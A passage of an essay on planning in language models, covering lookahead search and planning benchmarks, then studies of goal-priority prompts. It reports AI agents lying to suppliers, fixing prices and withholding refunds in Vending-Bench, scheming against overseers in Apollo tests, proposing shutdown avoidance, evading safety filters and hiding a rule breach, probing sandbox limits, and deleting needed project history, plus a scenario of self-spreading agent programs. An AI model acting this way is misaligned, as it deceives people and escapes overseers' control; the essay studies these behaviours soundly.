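Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, make the most developed case for such programs. They describe ordinary step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, meaning that at each step the model takes the action with the best score at that moment:

chosen action = argmax u(s, a), over the actions a available in situation s.

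Here u might be how plausible an action looks as the next step. Nothing requires it to reflect what happens later.

Suppose an organiser can take one of two actions today. Action A, a social media post, brings 5 registrations now and none later. Action B, an email to partner organisations, brings 2 now and another 10 when their newsletters go out.

| Action | Now | Next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
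| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 12 |

A greedy agent picks A because 5 is more than 2. An agent that looks one step further compares 5 with 12 and picks B.

Wang and colleagues argue that coherent long-term planning has three requirements. The agent has to look ahead, or it will never see the 10. It has to use later outcomes to evaluate the early choice, so that the 10 counts in favour of B. And it should commit to only one step at a time, because the 10 is an estimate, and the agent needs to be able to replan if the partners have closed their newsletters.

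### What the propositions prove

Wang and colleagues prove three main propositions, one of which is that a greedy agent can do arbitrarily badly. If B led to 1,000 registrations instead of 10, the agent would still pick A, and its loss would grow from 7 to 997.

Keeping more options open doesn't solve the problem. Beam search keeps several partial plans, those with the best scores so far. If it keeps two, both A and B survive in the example. But if a third action brings 4 registrations now and nothing later, beam search keeps that and A, and drops B before the 10 appears. However many plans it keeps, enough actions like the third could push out the best one.

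The remaining proposition is that in some environments, every agent that relies only on immediate scores gets nothing, while an agent that looks one step further gets the maximum.

Short lookahead has the same weakness at a greater distance, as a further result in the paper's appendix shows. If B's 10 registrations came one step later, the agent that chose B above would see 5 for A and 2 for B, and would pick A. For a task of H steps and an agent that can see the rewards of the next k steps, the loss in the worst case is at least

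R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋,

where R is the largest reward available at any one step and the brackets mean rounding down. With 13 steps, a view of three steps and rewards of 10, the agent could lose 30. (The paper counts depth inconsistently. What the main proposition calls one step of lookahead covers two rewards, which would be k = 2 in this formula.)

These are worst-case results. The proofs take an agent's scores as given and construct an environment in which those scores mislead it. They show that lookahead is sometimes necessary, but not how often real tasks require it.

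### How FLARE works

Wang and colleagues built a program called FLARE that meets all three requirements. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which also plays a part in systems that play Go. At each decision:

1. The model proposes a short list of actions, eight by default.
2. The program runs 16 simulations, each up to three steps long.
3. The model compares the simulated paths and scores each path as a whole.
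4. The program credits a path's score to every action on it, so that an action's value is the average score of the paths that pass through it.
5. The program carries out the first action with the highest value, then starts again from the new situation.

During the simulations, the program explores the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + 1.4 × √( log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1) ),

where Q is the action's average score so far, N(s) is how often the simulations have visited the situation, and N(s, a) is how often they have tried the action there. The second term is large for actions that the program has rarely tried, so an action that looks poor at first still gets some attention. In the organiser's example, this would give B a chance to show its 10.

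Wang and colleagues tested FLARE on questions that a model answers by following links in a database of facts, like the earlier question about a film director's nationality. They gave the model a part of the database that was guaranteed to contain a route to the answer. The table shows averages in percent. The accuracy averages cover four models and two agent frameworks.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Fell for a trap at the first step | Recovered after first error |
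|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 55.6 | 5.4 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 71.9 | 11.4 |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 17.8 | 29.7 |

FLARE scores about 11 or 12 points higher than greedy choice on each of the three question sets, CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA. In one of the two frameworks, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE scored 73.9% on CWQ, while the much larger GPT-4o scored 68.6% choosing greedily. In the other framework, the two were level.

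A trap is an action like A, with a high immediate score and poor prospects. The researchers used the immediate score to identify traps, so a greedy agent was almost bound to choose many of them. They got better evidence by forcing the first action. All the methods did equally well after a correct first action, and all failed after a trap. The early choice seems to account for most of the difference between the methods on these questions.

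FLARE used about 21,000 tokens on average, but without the short list of actions it needed about 61,000 to reach similar accuracy. The remaining failures came more from looping or stopping too early than from bad first moves.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 simulated household tasks, where it succeeded on 61.3% with ReAct alone and 77.8% with ReAct and FLARE. An agent that had learned by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%, a difference of less than one task in 200. Wang and colleagues say this agent has only "partial" lookahead and no search program. Its score casts doubt on their claim that coherent long-term behaviour requires an explicit planning mechanism outside the model's own reasoning.

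### Do reasoning models choose greedily?

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. None of these is a reasoning model, so the results can't show that reasoning models are greedy.

The theory doesn't settle the question either, because its proofs cover only agents whose scores leave out what comes later. A model that has written out both branches can include what comes later in its scores. If it then scores A at 5 and B at 12, it is right to pick B.

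Reasoning models write about more than one branch. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (January 2025) examined a mathematical reasoning trace from OpenAI's o1 and found that the model frequently returned to earlier points in its argument. Venhoff and colleagues also found backtracking in reasoning models. However, a model can write down alternatives without using them well. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) suggests that models trained to backtrack may reason at length but ineffectively.

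Chen and colleagues examined whether the lookahead in a model's written reasoning affects the move it chooses. They studied 14 of the 27 models in a four-in-a-row tournament, the ones whose full reasoning they could read. They used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 pieces of reasoning into search trees of the moves and replies each model had considered. The models looked about 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves. Earlier research put human players at 4 to 6, but it inferred their search trees from their moves, so the comparison is rough. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but looking further ahead made no difference once the researchers accounted for this.

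They next tried to predict each model's move from its search tree. One formula worked back from the ends of the branches, assuming best play by both sides. Another scored the board immediately after each candidate move and ignored later moves. The second formula predicted moves better for every model they analysed. On turns where only one formula was right, the second was right 1,236 times and the first 512 times.

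Finally, they deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the models' choice on 32–60% of turns. Putting back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced the rate to 2.5–4.5%. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well made almost no further difference.

If this is right, these models work out later outcomes but largely fail to use them when making the early choice. They may write down the 10 that follows B and still choose as if it weren't there. This suggests that asking for longer reasoning would not be enough to fix the problem.

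The evidence has limits, though. The paragraph that gives a model's move may also include the result of its deeper search, which would remain after the search was deleted. The study covers a single game and excludes closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their developers show only summaries of the reasoning. The short-sighted formula also isn't completely greedy, since it counts threats the opponent could carry out next.

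### Classical planning problems

Classical planning problems are a harder test of the final plan. Each specifies a starting situation, a goal and the permitted actions in a formal language called PDDL, so a program can check whether a plan works. Specialised programs called planners have solved such problems for decades.

Between 2022 and 2024, language models did badly on planning problems. Much of the evidence came from PlanBench, whose stacking puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Models failed even on simple problems, and when researchers replaced the meaningful names with random ones, some early models could not solve any. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan, though they can help other programs plan.

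This no longer holds for newer models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems in eight domains, some with as many as 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and each planner had 30 minutes per problem.

| Solver | Problems solved | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
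| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planner) | 234 | 234 |

Several of the models' plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 probably comes from training on problems that require reasoning. If so, the improvement would be the largest gain from explicit reasoning in any of these experiments, although the two models also differ in other ways.

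Memory can't explain all of this. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, even with random names. But it never recognised the other four, and on those it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than with the normal ones.

A valid plan doesn't prove that the model compared possible futures, because a simple rule can solve some domains. In the block puzzles, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from scratch. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path and must collect enough spanners for a job at the end. A greedy agent that walked past them would fail, but an agent can succeed by picking up every spanner. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner problems. Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes and can get them permanently stuck, has no such rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 each solved 15 of 45 Sokoban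 problems, while the best planner solved 22.

On PlanBench, some newer models gain little from outside help but others still gain a lot, so an operator can't assume that a newer model will plan as well without it. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models alone and with a PDDL planning program around them. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% either way. With the program, GPT-5-mini rose from 76.6% to 91.6%, and GPT-5.4, which did much worse alone, reached 100% on three of the four sets of problems.

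### When planning costs more than it gains

The waste is clearest on easy tasks. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On the software problems, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost for such tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24, with almost twice as many model calls and a longer history to process in each. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports full marks at all five effort levels on two programming tasks, although on one of them the top level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

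Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money. On tasks GPT-5.6-luna could solve either way, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low reasoning effort, so the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

Raising a model's effort can also make it fail tasks it had passed. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol's effort from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it passed five tasks it had previously failed but failed eight it had previously passed. Much of the loss may be luck, because they ran each task only once at each level. In repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. But in some cases the extra work itself did damage. In a repository cleanup task that GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort, it did more checking at maximum effort but also rewrote the project's history and deleted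 something it had to keep.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lower score in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* has a clearer explanation. Some tasks included a problem that was nobody's job, to test whether the agent would raise it. On tasks that Kimi could do alone at both settings, it passed 52% of these tests at default effort and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more but made 54 tool calls per run instead of 89. It concentrated on its own task and read less of the shared workspace, where the problem was. An event agent could similarly miss the email about the cancelled venue while refining the schedule.

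For classical planning problems, a specialised planner is usually a better choice than a large language model. The planner often finds a plan within seconds on a single processor, while the language model needs a cluster of expensive chips and uses orders of magnitude more energy.

Where a task has a reliable test of success, Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort setting and moving to the highest only after a failure. Compared with always using the highest setting, this raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. All eight models they tested solved more tasks this way, though the cost rose for four of them. Part of the improvement comes from having a second attempt. The method suits code that comes with tests, but not a plan whose result won't be known for six weeks.

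## What happens when a model is told to put one goal above everything else

A goal-priority prompt ranks one goal above everything else. This changes what counts as a good action, whereas raising the model's effort setting or putting a search program around it changes how the model looks for one. Operators can write such a prompt without meaning harm, since "do whatever it takes" is an ordinary thing to tell a sales team. But in tests, these prompts have led models to lie, break agreements and fix prices without being asked to.

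### Why the means change

People who ask a model to fill a hall leave a lot unsaid. They would rather it didn't deceive the public or break the law, and developers train models to take such things into account without a reminder. One simple way to picture the choice is that the model scores each action as

score(a) = V(a) − w × C(a),

where V(a) is the predicted goal value of action a, C(a) is how badly the action conflicts with everything else the model should respect, and w is how much weight the model gives to that conflict.

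Suppose the event agent has two options. Honest advertising would bring 170 people and has a C of zero. Advertising a famous speaker who hasn't agreed to come would bring 230 people but has a C of 100. If w is 1, honest advertising scores higher, 170 to 130. Telling the agent that attendance matters more than anything else pushes w towards zero, and once w falls below 0.6, the false advertisement scores higher. The numbers are invented, and models may not compute anything like this, but the example shows why an agent could lie without being asked to. The false advertisement was already the best option for attendance, and the instruction weakened the reason against it.

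Asking a model to plan, by contrast, may help it think of more options and predict their results better, but gives it no new reason to lower w. A careful planner that respects the usual limits would think of the false advertisement and reject it. An agent that only produces lists of tips might never think of it, however it weighted other considerations. The risk is greatest when a model searches well and gives little weight to anything except the goal. Urging a model to do its best doesn't require it to give anything up, and the effects are mild, like the somewhat better essays that Zhou and Ackerman recorded.

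Some limits rule actions out entirely instead of being weighed against the goal. The agent in *Outcome-Aware Agents* discards unsafe candidates before it compares the rest, so no goal value is high enough to bring them back. Language models sometimes behave as if they had limits of this kind. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, describes an example in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Claude Fable 5 lied and fixed prices while running a simulated business, but would not commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it.

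### Strong goals in safety tests

The best-known early tests of this kind came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In December 2024 it gave models a goal, told them in strong terms to achieve it, and let them discover that the people in charge were about to get in the way. Several leading models deceived or worked against those people in some runs. Apollo wanted to learn whether models could do this at all. Its tests were much less informative about how often models would do it in ordinary use, where few operators write such prompts.

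Hopman and colleagues studied ordinary use more directly in a March 2026 paper. They built four realistic settings in which an agent had an opportunity to misbehave. They separately varied agent factors, such as the instructions in the agent's prompt, and environment factors, which concern the situation in which it works. Earlier tests had often combined a forceful prompt with a tempting situation, which made it hard to tell which had caused the misbehaviour.

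By default, the agents misbehaved at a rate near zero, with 3% for one model in one setting. The rate became high when the researchers added short prompt passages they had written to encourage agency and goal-directedness. It stayed low when they instead used passages from the prompts of real products.

The agents therefore could misbehave but rarely did until a prompt elicited it. This is fairly good news about ordinary deployments, because it suggests that businesses don't often write such prompts by accident. It is less reassuring about people who would write them on purpose. Even a low rate can matter for an agent that works all day. An agent that misbehaves at 3% of its opportunities has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 100 opportunities, if each one is independent. Four settings also can't cover everything businesses ask of agents, and in another test, Vending-Bench, a plain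 commercial instruction has produced plenty of misconduct.

### Two endings for the same prompt

A few words at the end of a prompt can change what a model proposes. Hoscilowicz (2026) tested this on six versions of Qwen3 in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same intermediate steps useful. For example, an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown whether its goal is to fill a hall or cure a disease, because it can't do either once it is switched off.

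The test used 76 written scenarios designed to bring out strategies such as avoiding shutdown, gaining extra access, or deceiving people. Hoscilowicz ran each scenario with two endings. One prioritized finishing the task without interruption and encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act. The other required openness and compliance with human overrides, and forbade the strategies. GPT-5.2 judged whether each reply proposed or endorsed any of these strategies. The table gives the percentage that did.

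| Version of Qwen3 | Ending that put the task first | Ending that required compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, base | 65.91 | 23.53 |
| 4 billion, trained to follow instructions | 71.83 | 4.23 |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 81.69 | 9.86 |
| 30 billion, base | 60.00 | 25.35 |
| 30 billion, trained to follow instructions | 81.69 | 2.82 |
| 30 billion, reasoning | 73.24 | 4.23 |

The change was largest in the 30-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. Its percentages correspond to 71 scored replies, five fewer than the number of scenarios. With the first ending, 58 replies proposed or endorsed a strategy of this kind, nine were refusals on safety grounds, and four were ordinary answers. With the second, two replies proposed or endorsed such a strategy, 14 were refusals, and 55 were ordinary answers. The model refused a little more often with the second ending, but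 mostly it did the task without the strategies.

The base models changed least, probably because nobody had trained them to follow instructions, which suggests that much of the effect in the other models is instruction-following. Training a model to follow instructions makes it useful, but also lets a short sentence shift its behavior in either direction. Hoscilowicz points out that attackers can use this as easily as developers can. The problem is worst for open models, because an attacker who has the weights can also retrain the model.

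Hoscilowicz also reports that the larger models did better under the restrictive ending. The difference was two replies against three for the models trained to follow instructions, and three against seven for the reasoning models, but Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few percentage points. Both sizes are also far below the frontier, so the result doesn't show whether much stronger models would be harder to control.

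The headline figures have other limitations. Each model gave only one reply per prompt, an automatic judge labelled the replies, and a reply could count if the model merely endorsed a strategy without carrying it out. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues that a model that writes such a reply may behave differently as an agent with tools. Hoscilowicz also reports no results for the scenarios without either ending, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from encouraging the strategies and how much from forbidding them.

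The first ending also encouraged the model to keep hold of what it needed to finish the task, which was part of the behaviour the judge was looking for. In the event example, this would be like telling the agent to fill the hall and also to keep control of the booking account. Resisting a handover of the account would then be much weaker evidence of planning than if the agent had worked out for itself that losing the account would endanger the event. A better test of planning would state only the goal and let the model work out how to achieve it.

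### A year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for a simulated year. The agent searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and deals with complaints. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries can arrive late, and unhappy customers can ask for refunds. The agent pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

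The prompt gives the agent the main goal of maximising profits and its bank balance, and adds that "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. In the February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the agent was also told to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the balance. Manthorpe (2026) also reported this line in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Neither quoted line mentions lying, collusion or refunds.

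Opus 4.6 finished Vending-Bench with an average of $8,017.59, beating the previous record of $5,478.16 held by Google's Gemini 3, according to the summary of Andon Labs' results in Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It also left refunds unpaid, made false claims to suppliers and took part in price-fixing. Futurism adds that it steered competitors towards expensive suppliers. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* attributes the model's success to its willingness to take the instruction literally.

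Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, averaged $11,181.87 when it ran the business alone. Most reports about its conduct come from Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

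TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across the six games. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements, such as dividing up products or agreeing on minimum prices.

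It still didn't always win. In the July round that TechFeed describes, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

One episode shows how hard it is to tell a long plan from a series of short-sighted choices. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) retells it from a TechCrunch report. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but did not report it. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty.

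Suppose the three machines sell 90 bottles a day between them and customers always choose the cheapest. If everyone charges $2.15, each agent sells 30 bottles at a profit of 65 cents, which makes $19.50. If Sol alone charges $2.14, it sells all 90 at a profit of 64 cents, which makes $57.60. An agent that foresaw this might propose the agreement in order to break it. But an agent that looks only one step ahead could also propose the agreement and then break it, because a higher minimum price looks good on the first day and undercutting looks good on the next. Sol's reasoning from before the proposal would help show whether it planned to undercut the others from the start.

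Many of the other misdeeds need little lookahead. An agent that lies about a rival's quote expects a lower price in the next email. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and presented the results to a new supplier as its old supplier's prices. This was deliberate and required predicting how the supplier would react, but only one or two steps ahead. Fable 5 came closer to long-range planning when it planned to turn a competitor into a customer that depended on it for stock, so that it could control the competitor's prices.

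Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up.

### Same instruction, different conduct

Later models had the same basic task but behaved very differently. The balances below are averages from runs in which each model ran the business alone. The conduct described is what Andon Labs reports from either version of the test.

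| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed cartels in every arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

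The best result came from a model that never lied, so dishonesty was not necessary for success. It may still have helped the models that used it. When Opus 5.5 gave one supplier a false quote, the supplier matched it. Among the Claude models, better conduct has tended to come with lower scores. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than earlier models but earned less. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5, though that difference could be luck, because Opus 5's average has a margin of about $2,100 either way.

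Comparisons of conduct are noisy too. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. Andon Labs therefore compared the share of each model's emails that proposed coordination, and Fable 5's share was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

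### Obedience, role-play or planning that carries over

This misconduct has three common explanations. The models may simply be obeying the prompt, they may be playing a part in what they take to be a game, or they may be planning in a way that would carry over to real tasks. More than one of these can be true of the same run, because a model can obey an instruction by planning carefully inside what it believes is a simulation. But the explanations imply different results if the test changes.

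Obedience explains much of the agent's behavior. The operator told it that only the balance would count, and it acted accordingly. The Qwen3 results show how much one sentence can change what a model proposes, and Hopman and colleagues' results show that wording also affects what agents do. But obedience can't explain why models given much the same instruction behave so differently. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Astra had strong reason to bargain hard and did so without lying. People who hear "whatever it takes" usually understand that fraud is still out of the question, and some models evidently apply that limit more strictly than others.

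If obedience is the main cause, an operator should be able to remove most of the misconduct by adding one more sentence to the prompt. A test could run the same simulated year with three prompts: a plain request for profit, "whatever it takes", and "whatever it takes, but stay honest and within the law". Andon Labs' published results don't include this comparison. Misconduct that continued under the third prompt would be hard to explain as obedience and much more worrying.

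There is direct evidence for role-play. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs acknowledges on a slide that "Models behave differently in simulation" and suggests more realistic simulations and real-world tests as possible remedies.

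A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may do things it would refuse to do to actual customers, but that belief should make it equally willing to commit any offence. Fable 5 would not commit insurance fraud. It also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and then pursued it later in the same run. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depended more on how easily an offence would be detected than on how much harm it would do. If so, the model was responding to likely consequences for itself, which looks more like planning than acting out a role.

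Role-play can also mean imitating a character. A model trained on many stories of ruthless traders could write ruthless emails because they fit the part, without predicting what they would achieve. This is a form of Christiano's imitation route. Changing the consequences of misconduct would help testers distinguish imitation from planning. They could add suppliers who check quotes and stop dealing with liars, or a regulator who fines cartels, and tell the agent about them at the start. A planner that cares only about its balance should drop only the lies that no longer increase it. An agent playing a ruthless trader would be more likely to keep lying regardless. In the July arena games, the simulated management answered every report by saying that it might or might not act, and it never did, so the agents had little reason to expect a penalty.

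There is less evidence on the most important question, which is whether the planning would carry over to real work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 covers the company's own use of the model as well as its tests. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored, Opus 5 tried to get around a safety filter or a network restriction. Anthropic concluded that these attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task and served no independent goal. As in Vending-Bench, the model had a goal, met an obstacle, and chose a means that nobody had asked for, but here it did so outside a simulated business.

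The rates are closer than they look. If a completion is roughly one message, a rate of 0.01% would mean 0.3 to 0.6 incidents in a run of 3,000 to 6,000 messages. That is still far less misconduct than Andon Labs found in the arena, where Opus 5 was involved in cartels in every game. The two figures also cover different offences, since a company's engineers give a model few opportunities to fix prices.

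Anthropic also called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, based on an automated audit with about 3,200 sessions. This doesn't contradict Andon Labs' findings, because a model can do well on average and still behave badly in a particular kind of situation. The audit averages over about 1,600 varied scenarios, many of which don't involve a strong goal, while Vending-Bench gives the model a single goal for a simulated year.

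One case from the system card weakens the version of the role-play explanation in which models misbehave only when they know that nothing is real. A near-final version of Opus 5 broke an explicit rule about how it could fetch web pages, after reasoning that the rule didn't really apply, and did not tell the user. Researchers used a tool that translates activations into words. Its output suggested that the model represented its actions as deceptive and was considering how a grader would see them, although this was not a training exercise. If models sometimes treat real work as a graded exercise, behaviour that depends on believing in a test could also appear outside tests.

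Models running real businesses have so far been more incompetent than ruthless. In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's office for about a month, with a plain instruction to generate profits. According to TechRadar, the model offered to meet customers in person, described the blazer and tie it would wear, and never paid refunds it had promised. Unpaid refunds can therefore result from confusion as well as calculation. Futurism reports that in a later trial at a newspaper's offices, an AI shopkeeper ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

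These were older models, and stronger ones may do better. Andon Labs now runs *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Eight of the listed businesses had made at most four sales each, and all eight were losing money. A year of profitable trading in a simulation evidently doesn't guarantee quick profits from real customers. Real trading can still help to separate the explanations, because any misconduct would have real victims. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how the company monitored seven real vending machines with more than 500 users for deception and power-seeking.

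The most useful comparison would give the same model the same instruction in a simulated shop and a real one, with people ready to step in before anyone lost money. If the model lied only in the simulated shop, it was probably treating the simulation as a game. If it also lied in the real shop but stopped when the operator asked for honesty, the prompt would be the main cause. If it kept lying to real suppliers after that request, and only when lying was profitable, that would be the clearest sign that the planning carries over from the simulation.

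## Can a model switch itself into planning?

In every method described so far, an operator elicits the planning. A model might also elicit planning from itself, halfway through a job that nobody presented as a planning problem. It could decide to reason for longer before its next step. It could write plans and instructions that its later turns, or other copies of it, then follow. Or it could respond to failure by looking for means it hadn't considered.

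The event agent could do any of these. It might send a hundred routine emails with little thought, then stop and think hard when the venue cancels. It might keep a file of deadlines that it reads each morning, and give a copy of itself the job of finding another hall. If no hall in town is free, it might consider putting up a marquee in the park, or filing a false complaint to get another group's booking cancelled.

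### What models already do unprompted

Reasoning for longer is now a standard feature, since Anthropic and OpenAI both let their models partly decide how much to reason. A current model can send out reminders without reasoning first, then reason at length about a cancelled venue, without anyone changing a setting.

Longer reasoning isn't always planning. The models that played four-in-a-row made little use of the lookahead they wrote out. A model that stops to think at the right moment has probably been trained to do so, since Paglieri and colleagues needed training to teach a small model when to plan.

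Models also often write text for their own later use, most simply in a chain of thought. On longer jobs, agents keep to-do lists and notes in files, and when a conversation gets too long for the model's context window, many scaffolds have the model write a summary to continue from. Xu and colleagues found that unwritten plans extend only a few steps, but that limit doesn't apply to a plan in a file, which can guide an agent for days.

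Some scaffolds let a lead model divide a task among several other agents and write each one's prompt. These prompts work like an operator's, so a model could in principle elicit from its copies anything an operator could. If the event agent tells a copy to get a hall "whatever it takes", it has written a goal-priority prompt, even if the organiser's instructions were mild. The wording could matter a great deal, as it did in Hoscilowicz's test of two endings for the same prompt. Nobody seems to have published data on how often models drop the operator's limits when they delegate, although comparing the two sets of instructions would be simple.

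No developer sells a wider search for ways to reach a goal as a feature, so most of the evidence for it comes from reports of things going wrong. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, describes an agent that couldn't reproduce a bug because its copy of the software already included the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had solved the problem and looked for the existing fix instead of working one out.

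A more serious case involves the internal OpenAI model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests and strengthened the safeguards, then restored access under monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), traces the behaviour to training that taught the model not to give up. In his reading, the model kept trying even when it reached the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to work in.

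### The paperclip program

The best-known argument that a model could turn itself into a planner predates all of these systems. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Veedrac imagines a language model that seems about as harmless as a very clever model could be. It predicts text and answers questions. It has no wants or memory, it can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds, and its training never rewarded it for gathering resources or improving itself.

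The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user then asks for a better way. The model replies with a program of a few lines, which does the following:

1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model for code that would carry the idea out.
3. It runs the code.

Each query to a copy of the model starts with the same preface, which states the program's goal and explains how to query more copies.

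In what Veedrac calls the true ending, the user reads the program, decides not to run it and takes the original advice. Veedrac then considers what might happen if the user ran it. The program might crash, or place many irritating orders. But one copy might also identify poor coordination among the copies and suggest telling later ones how much time is left. Another copy rewrites the original program to do this. The programs spread to whatever computers they can reach. One branch starts keeping its results in a database, becomes far better organised than the others and shuts them down. The system is now improving itself in pursuit of paperclips, although the model inside it is no smarter and still has no desires.

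Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from how good the model's answers are, which Veedrac calls optimality in the title. In this view, a very good answer involves an agent only because an agent is the most effective tool available. If the user forbids the model to call itself, the model recommends calling a different one. If the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the advice is still dangerous because it is so good.

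This is Christiano's outer-program route, except that the model writes the program. The result is similar to the search programs that operators build, but cruder. Most of the consequentialist planning happens later, in the loop, but the model does a little when it replies, because it has to estimate what the program would achieve. Veedrac says that the decision to write code contains "some core shards of consequentialism".

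### Do the premises hold?

The story depends on four premises:

- The model knows that a program can query a model for ideas and carry them out.
- Such a program is sometimes a better answer than the ordinary one, and the model will then give it.
- Somebody runs the program.
- Once running, the program gets better at its task instead of breaking down.

Today's models have clearly learned about such programs in training, since developers have published a great many scaffolds since 2022. The model in the story makes up a plausible command for calling itself because it doesn't have the real one. The printed program also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so every copy would get a blank instead of the idea. Neither mistake would protect anyone now, because a coding agent that ran the program would probably see it fail and fix the mistakes.

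Whether to use an agent depends on the task. For buying a few boxes of paperclips, a shop is faster and more reliable than an agent. A team of agents can do better when there is a lot to search through. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of information that is hard to find on the web, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 answered 86.57% of questions with several agents and 83.73% in its best single-agent setup. But Wang and colleagues' results on household tasks suggest that a loop around the model may add less when the model has learned to plan for itself.

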